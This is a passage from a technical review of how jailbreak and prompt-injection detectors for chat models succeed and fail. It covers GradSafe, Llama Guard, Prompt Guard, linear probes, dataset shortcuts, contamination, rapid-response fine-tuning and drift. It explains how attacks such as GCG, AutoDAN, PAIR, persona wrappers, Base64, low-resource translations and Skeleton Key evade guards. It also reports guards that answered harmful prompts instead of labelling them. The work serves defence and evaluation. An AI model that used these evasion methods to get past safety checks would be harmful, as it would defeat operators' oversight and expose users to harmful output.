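SPD mostly recognised how each attack changed the chat model's output, rather than the harmful request. All three families carry similar harmful requests, so a detector that had learned to recognise those requests should have done reasonably well on all of them. The version of SPD trained on PAIR also caught 84% of PAP prompts, although it had no PAP examples. PAIR and PAP both use a language model to rephrase the request, so they may affect the chat model similarly even when their texts have little in common.

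### GradSafe's reversed ordering

In Min and colleagues' tests, GradSafe missed most GCG prompts and very few AutoDAN prompts, whereas Llama Guard 3 missed more AutoDAN prompts than GCG prompts. GradSafe checks for harmful requests, so it should have caught GCG's plainly worded ones easily.

The difference may come from which model each guard uses to process the prompt. Llama Guard 3 has its own weights, which GCG's search did not use. GradSafe uses the gradients of the chat model that the suffixes were made to affect. If a suffix suppresses the request inside the chat model, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found, it may also suppress the signal that GradSafe needs. JBShield, which also uses the chat model's internals, missed most of the GCG prompts too.

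AutoDAN also optimises its prompts against the chat model, so this explanation is incomplete. Far fewer AutoDAN prompts than GCG prompts drew a harmful answer from the chat model. The chat model may therefore have recognised most of the AutoDAN requests as harmful, giving GradSafe a clear signal. AutoDAN prompts are also so alike that 100 of them may test only a few wrappers. In Xin and colleagues' tests, GradSafe missed 27% of a different set of AutoDAN prompts.

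GradSafe's results require a change to this account, because whether a request is readable depends on the detector as well as the prompt. A request that is plain to a person or a separate guard may have little effect inside the model the attacker targeted.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work on chat models.

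Researchers attribute some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. The DAN prompt, for example, tells the model at length how to play a character and how to begin each answer. After such a beginning, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. The researchers tested this explanation by altering such instructions in prompts to GPT-4. The model gave harmful answers when a prompt forbade the usual phrases of refusal, but gave none when the prompt's rules were reversed.

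The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more from its pretraining data than its safety training covers. GPT-4 could follow requests in Base64, for instance, but its safety training probably included few or no examples of refusing encoded requests.

Mismatched generalisation can affect guards in two ways. A guard may understand a kind of text but have no labelled examples of it. Chat models have the same problem, and more data can fix it. A guard may also fail to understand text that the chat model behind it can follow. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because attackers can otherwise use abilities that the mechanisms lack.

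Chu and colleagues' results illustrate the second problem. Zulu translations succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-3.5 and 76% against GPT-4, but in no more than 21% against any of the six other chat models. A guard that can't interpret Zulu is therefore a large risk only when the chat model behind it can. Upgrading the chat model alone can make the same guard less adequate.

Competing objectives are less likely to affect a guard, because its developers train it to label text rather than to help the user. Prompt Guard, for example, outputs only label probabilities, so it can't answer a request. But many guards are fine-tuned from language models trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and some of that behaviour can remain.

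Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and found that two sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material requested, such as disinformation articles. Young suggests that the guards reverted to acting as assistants, as their base models had been trained to do.

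The percentages are approximate because Young counted long, conversational responses automatically and checked only a sample by hand. They are also shares of all responses, so they don't show that jailbreaks caused the behaviour. The input format may have contributed. When Young tried seven prompt templates on the Nemotron guard, between 13% and 21% of its outputs contained no usable label. A newer Granite guard wasn't one of the two that answered, so not all guards built on language models have this fault.

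If a guard answers a prompt instead of labelling it, the attack still fails as long as the operator's software blocks every prompt without a valid label and never shows the guard's output to the user. Leftover instruction-following can also make the guard give a wrong label, which is harder to notice. *Rapid Response* reports that Llama Guard 2 tends to follow instructions in the text it is judging, and attributes this to the guard being a fine-tuned language model.

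Competing objectives can therefore affect guards built on language models, but they probably don't explain most missed jailbreaks. GLiGuard's classifier and WildGuard share their main training data. WildGuard is a generative language model with 7 billion parameters, while GLiGuard's classifier is a much smaller encoder that produces only labels and was never trained to follow instructions. If instruction-following caused a large share of the misses, the encoder should clearly outscore WildGuard on WildGuardTest. *GLiGuard* reports that the encoder scored slightly lower, with an F1 of 87.5 against WildGuard's 88.9, and still missed harmful requests inside role-play.

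## What public attack data teaches a classifier

Public collections of jailbreaks are an easy source of labelled attacks, and a classifier trained on them usually scores well on other prompts from the same collections. This can happen for three reasons. The classifier may have learned a technique, such as the way persona prompts set up a character without rules. It may have learned a dataset shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label by revealing which dataset a prompt came from, such as an email layout shared by every attack in one collection. Or it may have memorised prompts that also appear in the test set, a problem known as contamination.

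Only knowledge of the attack technique helps a classifier detect attacks from other sources. A classifier could pass an ordinary test in any of the three ways, so finding out which one it used requires different test prompts.

| Test prompts | If it learned the technique | If it learned the dataset's look | If it memorised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks made and formatted like the training set | Caught | Caught | Missed |
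| The same technique from an unrelated source | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Harmless prompts in the dataset's format, without the technique | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

Real classifiers probably learn some of each, so actual results are less clear-cut than this.

A classifier can also learn a shortcut from the harmful request that an attack carries. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that use a chat model's internals, found that the released prompts for a suffix attack called SAA share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. A detector trained on them could score almost perfectly by recognising that request, without learning anything about suffixes. The researchers therefore combined the attack's template and suffixes with 850 different requests. As a control, they also tested the same requests without the suffix. A detector that flags these bare requests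 just as often is recognising the requests rather than the attack.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin used 18 public datasets to measure how much an ordinary test overstates a classifier's performance on unfamiliar data. The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails, code and software tool output. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and emails from the Enron corpus.

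The classifier is a linear probe, which works from a language model's internal activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the prompt, and the probe takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the end of the user's message in the model's last layer. Its score is

σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is that list of numbers, **w** holds one learned weight for each, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability. The language model itself doesn't change, so training a new probe takes only minutes. That makes it practical to repeat the experiment for every dataset.

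Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead takes 17 rounds, each training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out (Gandalf and Mosscap count as one dataset).

Cross-validation gave an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.996, the datasets' official test splits gave 0.997, and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. A randomly chosen attack therefore scored below a randomly chosen harmless prompt about once in 250 comparisons under cross-validation and about once in 11 when the test dataset was left out of training. The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out AUC was 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

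Six datasets have official test splits, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each one.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and jailbreaks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
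| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The losses range from 1 to 25 points. The loss on SafeGuard may be so small because the remaining datasets resemble it, and Fomin warns that the protocol understates the problem when datasets share a method of construction. Detection also varies by model. When InjecAgent was left out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of its injections, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

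Some of the fall in AUC may come from differences in calibration between probes. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so they have no AUC of their own. Fomin pools the scores from all 17 probes, and if one probe tends to give lower scores than another, its attacks can rank below the other's harmless prompts even though each probe ranks well by itself. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. But these differences can't explain the AUC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of hidden injections, because a single probe gave all the scores.

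The variation in thresholds is itself a practical problem, because a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit new data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors under changing attacks, reports that the vendor evaluation *Gate AI* (2026) uses leave-one-dataset-out testing to measure this problem.

Fomin found no malicious prompts duplicated across datasets, so copied attacks can't have raised the leave-one-dataset-out scores. Near copies within a dataset could have raised the cross-validation scores, because cross-validation can put them on both sides of the split. Leaving out a dataset removes these copies, its formatting and any technique that only it contains, so the gap between the two protocols combines all three effects.

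Leaving a dataset out of training can also remove a kind of content. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of plain harmful requests. Formatting may explain part of the gap, but half of HarmBench's text requests also ask for copyrighted material or come with a passage of context, which is not typical of AdvBench.

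Fomin also held out whole categories. When neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was in training, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. When neither of the two jailbreak datasets was in training, accuracy on those fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. But the probe may still have trained on jailbreaks, because Fomin's list of held-out jailbreak datasets doesn't include Jayavibhav or Qualifire, which also contain them. The small drop therefore doesn't establish that the probe can recognise jailbreaks without training on any.

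### Dataset shortcuts and the retention formula

A shortcut is especially easy to learn when every example in a dataset has the same label. If every Enron email is harmless, any feature that identifies an Enron email also predicts the right label. Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on the mixed datasets after excluding the nearly all-malicious BIPIA.

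Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The prompts therefore contain information about their source, but this result doesn't show that the attack classifier uses it. Some of that information is also legitimate, since office emails and requests for malware differ in topic.

To find out what the attack classifier uses, Fomin trained a version on features from a sparse autoencoder. This tool re-expresses a model's activations as a very large set of features, only a few of which are active for any token, and people can often interpret them. Each feature gets a retention score,

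*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ ),

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* when the classifier trains on everything and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 and keeps it whichever dataset is missing, except that without one of them the weight drops to 0.5. Its retention is 0.25. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this definition. For Gemma-3-27B, 22 (44%) were. The percentage depends heavily on the cutoff. For the Llama model, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

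Eight of the 14 were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were clearly more active on malicious prompts, so a simple check would have accepted them as signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

A feature can have low retention without being spurious. Mosscap accounts for six shortcut features, more than any other dataset that Fomin names, and is the only large collection of password-extraction attempts. A feature that recognised such attempts from any source would still lose much of its weight without Mosscap, and so count as a shortcut. The formula detects dependence on one dataset but can't distinguish a formatting quirk from a real technique that no other dataset covers.

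Another reason Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap is that removing all 14 features lowered the AUC averaged over the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry the same information.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways of making the classifier less dependent on particular datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets.

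| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second model that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
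| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to recovering 8 points. The list is a little less comprehensive than it looks, because the original classifier already balanced the two classes. Fomin also says the tuning was not exhaustive, and the first remedy's results were unstable from run to run.

Removing the 16 directions was the most informative attempt. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin infers that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying an attack, so removing one damages the other. One would expect this overlap if datasets differ in which attacks they contain as well as in how they look.

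These experiments used probes on a fixed language model. Training a guard such as Prompt Guard adjusts the whole model, which might make the guard more or less prone to shortcuts. Fomin did not retrain any such guard with datasets left out.

### Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 by attack type

Fomin ran two finished guards on the same collection. The table shows the share of prompts that each guard flagged, and the share that the leave-one-dataset-out probe flagged with its threshold set to match Llama Guard 3's false positive rate.

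| Prompts | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Injections hidden in other text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

As expected of a harm classifier, Llama Guard 3 caught almost all the plain harmful requests but few of the prompts whose problem is the attack technique. The probe did better than both guards on jailbreaks at this operating point, but with its threshold set to match Prompt Guard 2's much lower false positive rate, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks, less than half as many as Prompt Guard 2.

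Prompt Guard 2's 48.5% on jailbreaks is far below what attack detectors score on well-known persona prompts. The first Prompt Guard, for instance, caught all 1,000 human-written jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' tests. Most of Fomin's jailbreaks come from WildJailbreak, which combines users' familiar tactics with new wording. The lower figure therefore suggests that Prompt Guard learned the text of popular jailbreaks better than the tactics behind them. But this comparison is between two different versions of Prompt Guard, and about a third of Fomin's jailbreak prompts come from a multilingual set, so language may account for some of the misses. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* does state, though, that the larger Prompt Guard 2, the size Fomin tested, was also trained on non-English attacks.

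Prompt Guard 2 may have flagged 100% of the password extraction prompts because of their system prompt. Every Mosscap prompt includes the same system prompt, which tells the model never to reveal a password whatever instructions it receives, and Fomin passed this text to the guard along with the user's message. A detector from the security company Protect AI also flagged 100% of these prompts, and Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* advises against using the detector on system prompts because it raises false alarms. Testing this explanation would require harmless messages with the same system prompt, which Mosscap doesn't contain. A dataset shortcut can therefore inflate a guard's test score even if the guard never trained on the dataset.

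Prompt Guard 2 also flagged over a third of the plain harmful requests, which it should allow under Meta's definition of an attack. Its training data may be the reason. Public GCG prompts often contain AdvBench requests, so a detector trained on those prompts could learn to treat the requests themselves as a sign of an attack, as *Beyond AUROC*'s example suggests. This is a guess, because Meta doesn't name its training datasets.

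### Public prompts against newly written ones

A dataset left out of a classifier's training may still have been in the underlying language model's pretraining data. *Gate AI* argues that this is almost certainly true of public injection datasets for any detector built on a modern language model. Its three examples, Deepset, SafeGuard and BIPIA, are all in Fomin's collection. When these datasets were left out of the probe's training, its accuracy on them ranged from 63.1% for BIPIA to 96.7% for SafeGuard, so pretraining exposure evidently doesn't guarantee detection.

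*Gate AI* proposes two checks for contamination. The first compares a detector's score on each dataset with how widely that dataset appears in public text. The result would be hard to interpret, because the most widely copied attacks may also be the easiest to recognise. The second tests the detector on attacks created after the model's pretraining ended.

Young made a similar comparison by testing ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points. Young concludes that contaminated training data may make benchmark results misleading, and recommends judging guards by how well they generalise.

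The two sets differ in their share of harmless prompts as well as their age. The public set contains 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless conversations, while only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless. A guard that allows nearly everything would therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it had not been trained on any of it. Young also reports each guard's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, so its accuracy on the harmful prompts in each set can be estimated. The estimates are ranges because the guards' verdicts on the 10 harmless new prompts aren't known.

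| Guard | Accuracy: public prompts | Accuracy: new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. It caught about a fifth of them in both sets, and it scored higher on the public set because it correctly allowed the harmless conversations there. Qwen3Guard's drop is still more than 50 points, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't explain it.

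Granite Guardian's small drop may not be a sign of good generalisation either. It blocked 49.9% of all harmful prompts and, according to Young, allowed only 12.5%. It apparently gave no usable verdict on the remaining 37.6%. It was also one of the guards that sometimes answered prompts instead of labelling them. A guard that often fails to produce a label can have similar scores on old and new prompts without recognising either well.

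The new prompts also use a different kind of attack. About half present a harmful request as academic research or business work, whereas most of the harmful public prompts are jailbreaks that circulated online. Across all the guards, the error rate was 96.8% on the business prompts and 76.6% on the research ones, compared with about 55% on the public jailbreaks and 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's plain requests. These figures show that professional framing is hard to detect, but not that novelty is the reason. To test that, Young would have needed new prompts in an old style, such as freshly written personas, or old prompts in the professional style.

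Some of the new prompts could pass as innocent questions. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is ordinary safety advice. Another asks for help with a late refund after a death in the family, which a harm classifier has no reason to block. The labellers agreed almost perfectly on whether such prompts should be refused or allowed, but their labels may still not match the guards' policies.

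The labels on the public prompts may also be unreliable. Many of these prompts come from JailbreakHub, which stores wrappers separately from harmful questions. If Young tested the wrappers without adding a question, Llama Guard 3 could reasonably have allowed many of them. That would help explain why it did so much worse in Young's test than in the tests by Min and colleagues, where it caught two thirds of the JailbreakHub prompts.

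Sample size is a smaller concern for the main result, because the 95% interval for Qwen3Guard's 33.8% runs from about 27% to 42%, far below 91%. But several of the new categories contain just 10 prompts, and one study's choice of attack styles can't represent new attacks in general, however many examples it includes. Young also acknowledges that the choice may be biased towards styles expected to succeed.

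WildGuard's published training data doesn't include the public collections that Young used, although the real chat logs in that data may contain some of the same jailbreaks. WildGuard's score still dropped by 45.6 points, so a large drop can occur without known contamination. Young concedes that contamination "cannot be definitively proven" and that a change in the type of prompt could also explain the gap.

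### A score of 1.000 and a score of 0.000

A more extreme contrast may not be better evidence of memorisation. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, tested Protect AI's injection detector on two sets. Its F1 score was 1.000 on one and 0.000 on the other, the 200 requests in JailbreakBench. They interpret this to mean that the detector memorised public data and then failed completely on attacks published after its release.

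The first set, though, is 50 prompts that a language model generated for the GuardNet project, not a public benchmark. The researchers acknowledge some leakage, because the model may have reproduced publicly known attacks, but Protect AI can't have trained on the set itself. A competent injection detector should also get a perfect score on prompts that resemble well-known injections. Because the set has only 50 prompts, the Protect AI detector's true accuracy on such prompts could be as low as about 93%.

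Half of the JailbreakBench requests are harmful and half are harmless, and none contains an attack. According to Protect AI's model card, the detector identifies prompt injections and "does not detect jailbreak attacks". It is not presented as a harm classifier, so allowing a plain harmful request is the intended behaviour. Some of the JailbreakBench requests are also not new, because they come from AdvBench, which is older than the detector.

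Fomin's results test the two explanations. The detector caught 0% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which matches its result on JailbreakBench, but it caught 73.6% of Fomin's jailbreaks while flagging 4.2% of harmless prompts. If it had only memorised its training data, it should have missed most of these jailbreaks too, unless they were in that data. What the detector was built to recognise explains the 0% result much better than memorisation does.

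The 73.6% result also shows that a detector can learn more from public data than its developer intended. Despite the disclaimer about jailbreaks, Protect AI's training data includes a public jailbreak-classification dataset, and the detector may have learned to recognise jailbreaks from it.

The other results on JailbreakBench fit the same explanation. A detector trained on that jailbreak dataset caught 8% of the harmful requests, while two general language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, caught 87% and 91% when asked to judge the prompts. GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful requests but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score was 0.714, which its developers present as competitive. A detector that blocked every prompt would score 0.667 on a set that is half harmful.

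*GuardNet* has better evidence about the value of varied training data. The first version of its classifier scored well on its own training sources but had an F1 of only 0.46 on Deepset's injections, which Neves and colleagues had held out. After they added datasets covering more languages and attack techniques, the score rose to 0.87 with the same architecture. Stronger regularisation, a standard way of discouraging memorisation, added only about 0.05 when they tried it on the same data. Public injection collections can overlap, but if the added datasets contain no copies of Deepset's prompts, the classifier learned something from public data that carried over to a new dataset.

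### Exposure to a benchmark can transfer

Training a model on a benchmark may also improve its performance outside that benchmark. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer chat models resist jailbreaks better only because their training data included HarmBench. They fine-tuned two older chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench and ran 13 attacks on them. They then repeated the attacks with new harmful goals, filtered to remove any that were close to HarmBench in wording or meaning.

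Averaged over both models and all the attacks, the attack success rate fell from 60.0% to 32.1% on HarmBench and from 58.7% to 32.6% on the new set. The paper reports these drops as 27.9% and 26.1%, but those figures are percentage points. The proportional reductions are about 47% and 44%. Exposure seems to have helped almost as much with new goals as with the ones in training, which simple memorisation can't explain.

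However, it is doubtful that the two figures are really so close. The 13 success rates for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for the fine-tuned Qwen on the new set, so at least one column must be a copying error. If the Mistral figures are correct, the attack success rate against it fell by 35 points on HarmBench and 18 on the new set, so only about half the benefit transferred. If the Qwen figures are correct, that model improved by 20 points on HarmBench, which it trained on, and by 34 on the new set, which it didn't train on. That would be odd.

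Mistral's results on the new set don't depend on the duplicated column. The average success rate of attacks on Mistral fell from 55% to 37%, so some transfer probably occurred. The size of the fall is still uncertain, because another table in the paper gives Mistral's original success rate for one attack, DrAttack, as 54% instead of 2%. With that figure, the fall would be 22 points instead of 18.

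The new set changed the harmful goals but kept the same 13 attack methods, so it shows that the benefit extended to new goals but doesn't test new methods. If Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only on HarmBench's plain requests, the models became harder to jailbreak without training on any jailbreak wrapper.

Chat models also differ from guards in ways that limit the comparison. A chat model can resist an attack by refusing more requests of every kind, or by becoming less able to follow complicated instructions. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from more refusals overall, which would be equivalent to a higher false positive rate in a guard.

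## What changes when examples of the missing family are added

If a guard misses an attack family because its training data had no examples of it, adding examples should fix the problem. Researchers can test this by comparing a guard before and after an update, since both versions share the same base model and original training. In the published tests, a small amount of new data removed most of the misses. Few of these tests include harmless prompts written in the same form as the attacks, so it is harder to tell whether the guards learned to recognise harmful requests in that form or only the form itself.

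### One example of each strategy

*Rapid Response* was the first systematic test of this kind. The researchers put Llama Guard 2 in front of three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and attacked them with PAIR, Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking, ciphers, ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key. ReNeLLM hides a request inside a task such as completing a table, and Skeleton Key asks the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing.

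The researchers then updated the guard using as little as one successful example of each strategy. Because a single example contains little variety, they had another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, summarise the strategy and apply it to other harmful requests, producing 1,000 new examples per strategy. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these examples and an equal number of ordinary prompts from WildChat.

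After training, the researchers reset the threshold so that the system refused the same share of prompts as before. This prevented the guard from improving just by blocking more. With the new threshold, refusals rose only slightly on separate WildChat prompts.

With one example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of them. Both figures are relative reductions, averaged over the chat models.

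Much of this improvement comes from the generated variants. In one comparison, the researchers left them out and repeated the original examples until the dataset was the same size. About 12% of attacks then succeeded, averaged over both test sets, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variants. Since the datasets were the same size, the difference came from the variety of the data. A more capable generator also helped, though not consistently. The attack success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest.

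Some of the variants were poor. In one case, the generator was supposed to produce a request for bomb-making instructions but produced a question about how to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Any prompts like this that stayed in the training data trained the guard to block harmless requests because of their wrapper.

### Why fine-tuning transferred better than text patterns

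*Rapid Response* also tested regular expressions, which are patterns that match sequences of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each observed attack and each generated variant, and revised any pattern that also matched prompts known to be harmless. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective against the altered versions.

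This is expected of a method that depends on exact text, because a pattern written for one wording may fail when an attacker misspells a word or changes the layout. Llama Guard 2 could already recognise some harmful requests before the update, and fine-tuning could build on that ability.

The altered attacks, which the researchers call "out-of-distribution", are variants of strategies in the training data, not new families. The altered cipher attack used Morse code where the training examples used other codes, and the altered many-shot attack only added more examples. The researchers never left a whole strategy out of training, so the 93.6% fall doesn't show how well a guard trained on five strategies would detect a sixth. They also chose the alterations themselves and didn't search for ones the updated guard would miss.

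The results could also partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than between attacks and harmless prompts. In both training and testing, the attacks used requests from AdvBench and the harmless prompts came from WildChat, though no AdvBench request appeared in both. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning on WildChat partly explains why refusals on WildChat stayed low. A stricter test would put harmless requests inside the same six wrappers.

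### Ten months of drift

A guard that is up to date at deployment may become outdated. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and tested it on the rest without retraining. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 wrappers on the website JailbreakChat. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring wrappers whose vote counts were high or growing fast, and paired each with a different harmful request. The sample therefore simulates what users might have sent. It also excludes multi-turn attacks and prompts written for a single request. Most of the drift is probably new wording for familiar techniques, such as personas.

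To keep up, Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on new prompts, treating the labels from the previous version as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced misses over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on the true labels did no better.

The method works only if the detector already recognises most of each week's new jailbreaks. If it misses one, it labels that prompt harmless and then trains on that wrong label. The table shows how often the detector missed jailbreaks under less favourable conditions, at a false positive rate of 1%.

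| Model and starting data | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama, one week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama, one week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama, one week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month | Weekly | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama with only its final layer trained, one month | Weekly | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

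With only a week of starting data, retraining the detector on its own labels was no better than not retraining it. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, to save money, also failed, with 2.2% missed. Piet and colleagues ran most of these variations once, and their estimate for the never-retrained detector is uncertain by about two points, so the small differences mean little. The results with correct labels, in the last column, are much more consistent. Every version missed 0.3% or less, including the smallest model. For human-written jailbreaks of this kind, a lack of labelled data caused almost all the misses.

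Piet and colleagues also ran Prompt Guard on the whole collection. With its threshold set to block 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks. Its perfect score on human-written jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' tests probably came at a threshold that blocked a much larger share of harmless prompts.

### Testing a wrapper by its effect

Weekly retraining did not prepare the detector for automated attacks. Piet and colleagues generated 24 suffixes with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN, combined each with 50 harmful requests, and ran the prompts through the detector. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful response from the chat model.

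GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words, and every jailbreak in the detector's training data also contained a harmful request. A detector that had learned to recognise such requests should have caught far more than 14% of GCG attacks. This one evidently learned the wrappers around them instead, so training on thousands of jailbreaks helped little against a different kind of wrapper.

The AutoDAN result is harder to interpret because two attacks have that name. One starts from a human-written persona, and the other uses gradients to help generate readable text. Piet and colleagues appear to cite both. A detector trained on so many human-written personas should have done better than 10% on the first attack, but the low figure is less surprising if they used the second.

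A second proposed method, active monitoring, is for unfamiliar attacks and tests the effect of the wrapper, the text around the harmful request. The system first checks whether the chat model's response was harmful. If so, GPT-4o-mini separates the wrapper from the request, and the system puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapper. It sends these prompts to a small chat model that normally refuses such requests. If the responses cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the wrapper as a jailbreak.

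The substituted requests must cover different kinds of harm because a model sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one again. If it did this every time, all ten responses would be harmful in the same way and would give no evidence about whether the wrapper works on other requests.

| Attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
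| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

*Share of the prompts that drew a harmful response.*

Active monitoring can detect a wrapper unlike anything in a training set, because the wrapper's effect of defeating refusals is enough to identify it. Most of the method's misses on these two attacks occurred because GPT-4o-mini could not separate the wrapper from the request when part of the text was nonsense.

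It is less useful as a filter, because it acts only after the chat model has produced a harmful response and needs up to ten more responses to reach a verdict. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the successful human-written jailbreaks and 18.5% of all human-written attempts. It also misses jailbreaks written for one particular request, because they stop working when the request changes. These probably include many PAIR and TAP prompts, although Piet and colleagues didn't test this.

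The study suggests using active monitoring to find new attacks, which analysts could then add to the detector's training data. It did not include retraining the detector on the GCG or AutoDAN prompts, so it doesn't show how many examples the detector would need.

### Updating a guard one attack at a time

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measure how many examples a guard needs. They first tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests, initially in plain words and then inside three kinds of attack: CodeChameleon, Base64 and SmartGPT, which splits the request into strings that the model has to join.

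| Form of the request | Blocked by Llama Guard |
|---|---|
| Plain words | 72% |
| SmartGPT | 50% |
| CodeChameleon | 20% |
| Base64 | 12% |

The paper describes the three attacks as unseen in Llama Guard's training. That is plausible, but Meta hasn't disclosed enough about the later versions to confirm it. Llama Guard also allowed 28 of the plain requests, so only part of each miss rate is due to the attack.

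Their own guard, AdaptiveGuard, builds on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters. It decides which prompts to learn from by measuring how far each one lies from its training data:

*d*_c(*x*) = √( (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c) ).

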